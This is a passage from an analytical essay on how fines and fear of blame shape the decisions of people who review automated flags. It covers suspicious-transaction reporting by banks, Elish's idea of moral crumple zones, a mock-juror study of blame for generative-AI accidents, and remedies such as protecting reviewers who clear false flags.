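Suppose filing a report costs $100 and the government uncovers one in ten unreported cases. With a fine of $100,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 1% chance of being laundering. With a fine of $25 million, which Riggs Bank paid for failing to file reports, it reports anything with more than one chance in 25,000. If one customer in 10,000 were guilty, as in the invented example, the bank would report even customers it had no evidence about either way.

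With very low fines, the bank in the model does not monitor transactions. With moderate fines, it monitors them and reports only the suspicious ones, which is best for society. With very high fines, it reports everything. Innocent and guilty customers are then equally certain to be reported, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no reports. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

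The model even implies that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering. The government investigates those more intensively, so a bank that doesn't report them already runs a greater risk of a fine.

Evidence from outside the model is mixed. Takáts points out that American fines and reports rose together while prosecutions fell. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that in most of the countries it compared, banks and other firms afraid of penalties filed more reports and the information got worse, but this did not happen in the Netherlands. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase was not limited to poor reports. This contradicts a crude version of the theory, in which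 any pressure produces poor reports. It fits the full model if Italian banks had been monitoring too little, because some pressure then improves the reports.

### The nearest person

Software can't be punished, so people look for someone else to blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

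Elish's main example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge for the critical water level. Misled by other readings, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. The control room's design and management's neglect of a recurring fault got less attention.

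Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while the technician's display showed no dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and most people heard of the case only after months of investigation had established the cause.

Elish's claim is about who people think is at fault, which is separate from who pays. Institutions, not their staff, paid Michigan's settlement, Uber's fine and nearly all the damages in American civil rights cases against police. These cases do not fit a simple version of the theory, but they don't show who people blamed. Lawsuits are also a skewed sample, because claimants sue whoever has money, and a quiet reprimand leaves no public record. The New Zealand supermarket inquiry fits Elish's claim well,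 since it attributed all nine wrongful approaches to human error, although the staff had poor images to work from.

People can also blame the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a company's files. The jurors could blame the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person using it, or the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

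In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user got a larger share of the blame once the AI was removed from the list. Much of that is arithmetic, since the AI's share had to go to the remaining parties. After allowing for this, the victim or the user still took on extra blame in 27% of answers. One juror who had given the AI 15% raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, while cutting the company's from 40% to 30%. No group repeated the exercise with the AI still on the list, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. None of the accidents involved someone checking flags, but a reviewer is in much the same position as the user.

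Fear of blame moves a reviewer's threshold for upholding a flag only when it makes one kind of mistake worse for her relative to the other. If she takes the blame for every mistake, and U and C rise by the same proportion, her threshold stays the same. A crumple zone therefore doesn't by itself make reviewers uphold too many flags.

### Changing the reviewer's costs

Publishing error rates is the cheapest remedy, and the brain bleed experiment shows it can work. The published figure has to be the share of flags that are false, because jurors who heard only that the invented system is 99% accurate would probably blame a reviewer more for overriding it. For the same reason, publication might backfire where flags are usually right. If jurors knew that 99.5% of the Metropolitan Police's face matches were correct, an officer who dismissed a correct match could look reckless.

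An institution could act on C directly by promising not to discipline a reviewer who clears a flag that turns out to be true, provided she made the required checks and wrote down the evidence against the flag. If this lowered her ratio from 49 to 9, the number of innocent people she accuses in the invented example would fall from 547 to 118, but she would also find only 56 guilty people instead of 75. The best evidence that such protection changes decisions comes from Kentucky. Reviewers could abuse the protection by pasting a stock phrase into every file, so somebody would have to recheck a sample of the cleared flags.

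Penalties for upholding false flags raise U. Penalties about five and a half times as large would have the same effect on the threshold as that protection. But a penalty deters only if someone discovers the mistake, and it can't help a reviewer recognise a misleading file. After a scandal, managers may punish every mistake more harshly, which leaves the ratio unchanged and makes the job worse.

It would be better to make the institution pay. Takáts proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which doesn't require anyone to know which reports are false. A benefit agency could instead automatically pay a fixed sum to everyone whose money it wrongly stops. If that sum were £100, HMRC would have owed about £1.4 million to the eligible families whose child benefit it stopped, instead of the £3,200 it had paid by April 2026. Even that might not have changed HMRC's plans, given the savings it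 expected. A larger payment would affect reviewers' decisions only if managers changed what they ask reviewers to do.

Of these remedies, protecting reviewers who give reasons for clearing a flag has the most direct evidence behind it and is the easiest for a single institution to adopt. It works best if the institution also sets a threshold for upholding flags, for example that staff should uphold a flag only when they think it has at least a one in ten chance of being true. Supervisors can then check each reviewer's decisions against that threshold, using cases whose answers the supervisors already know.
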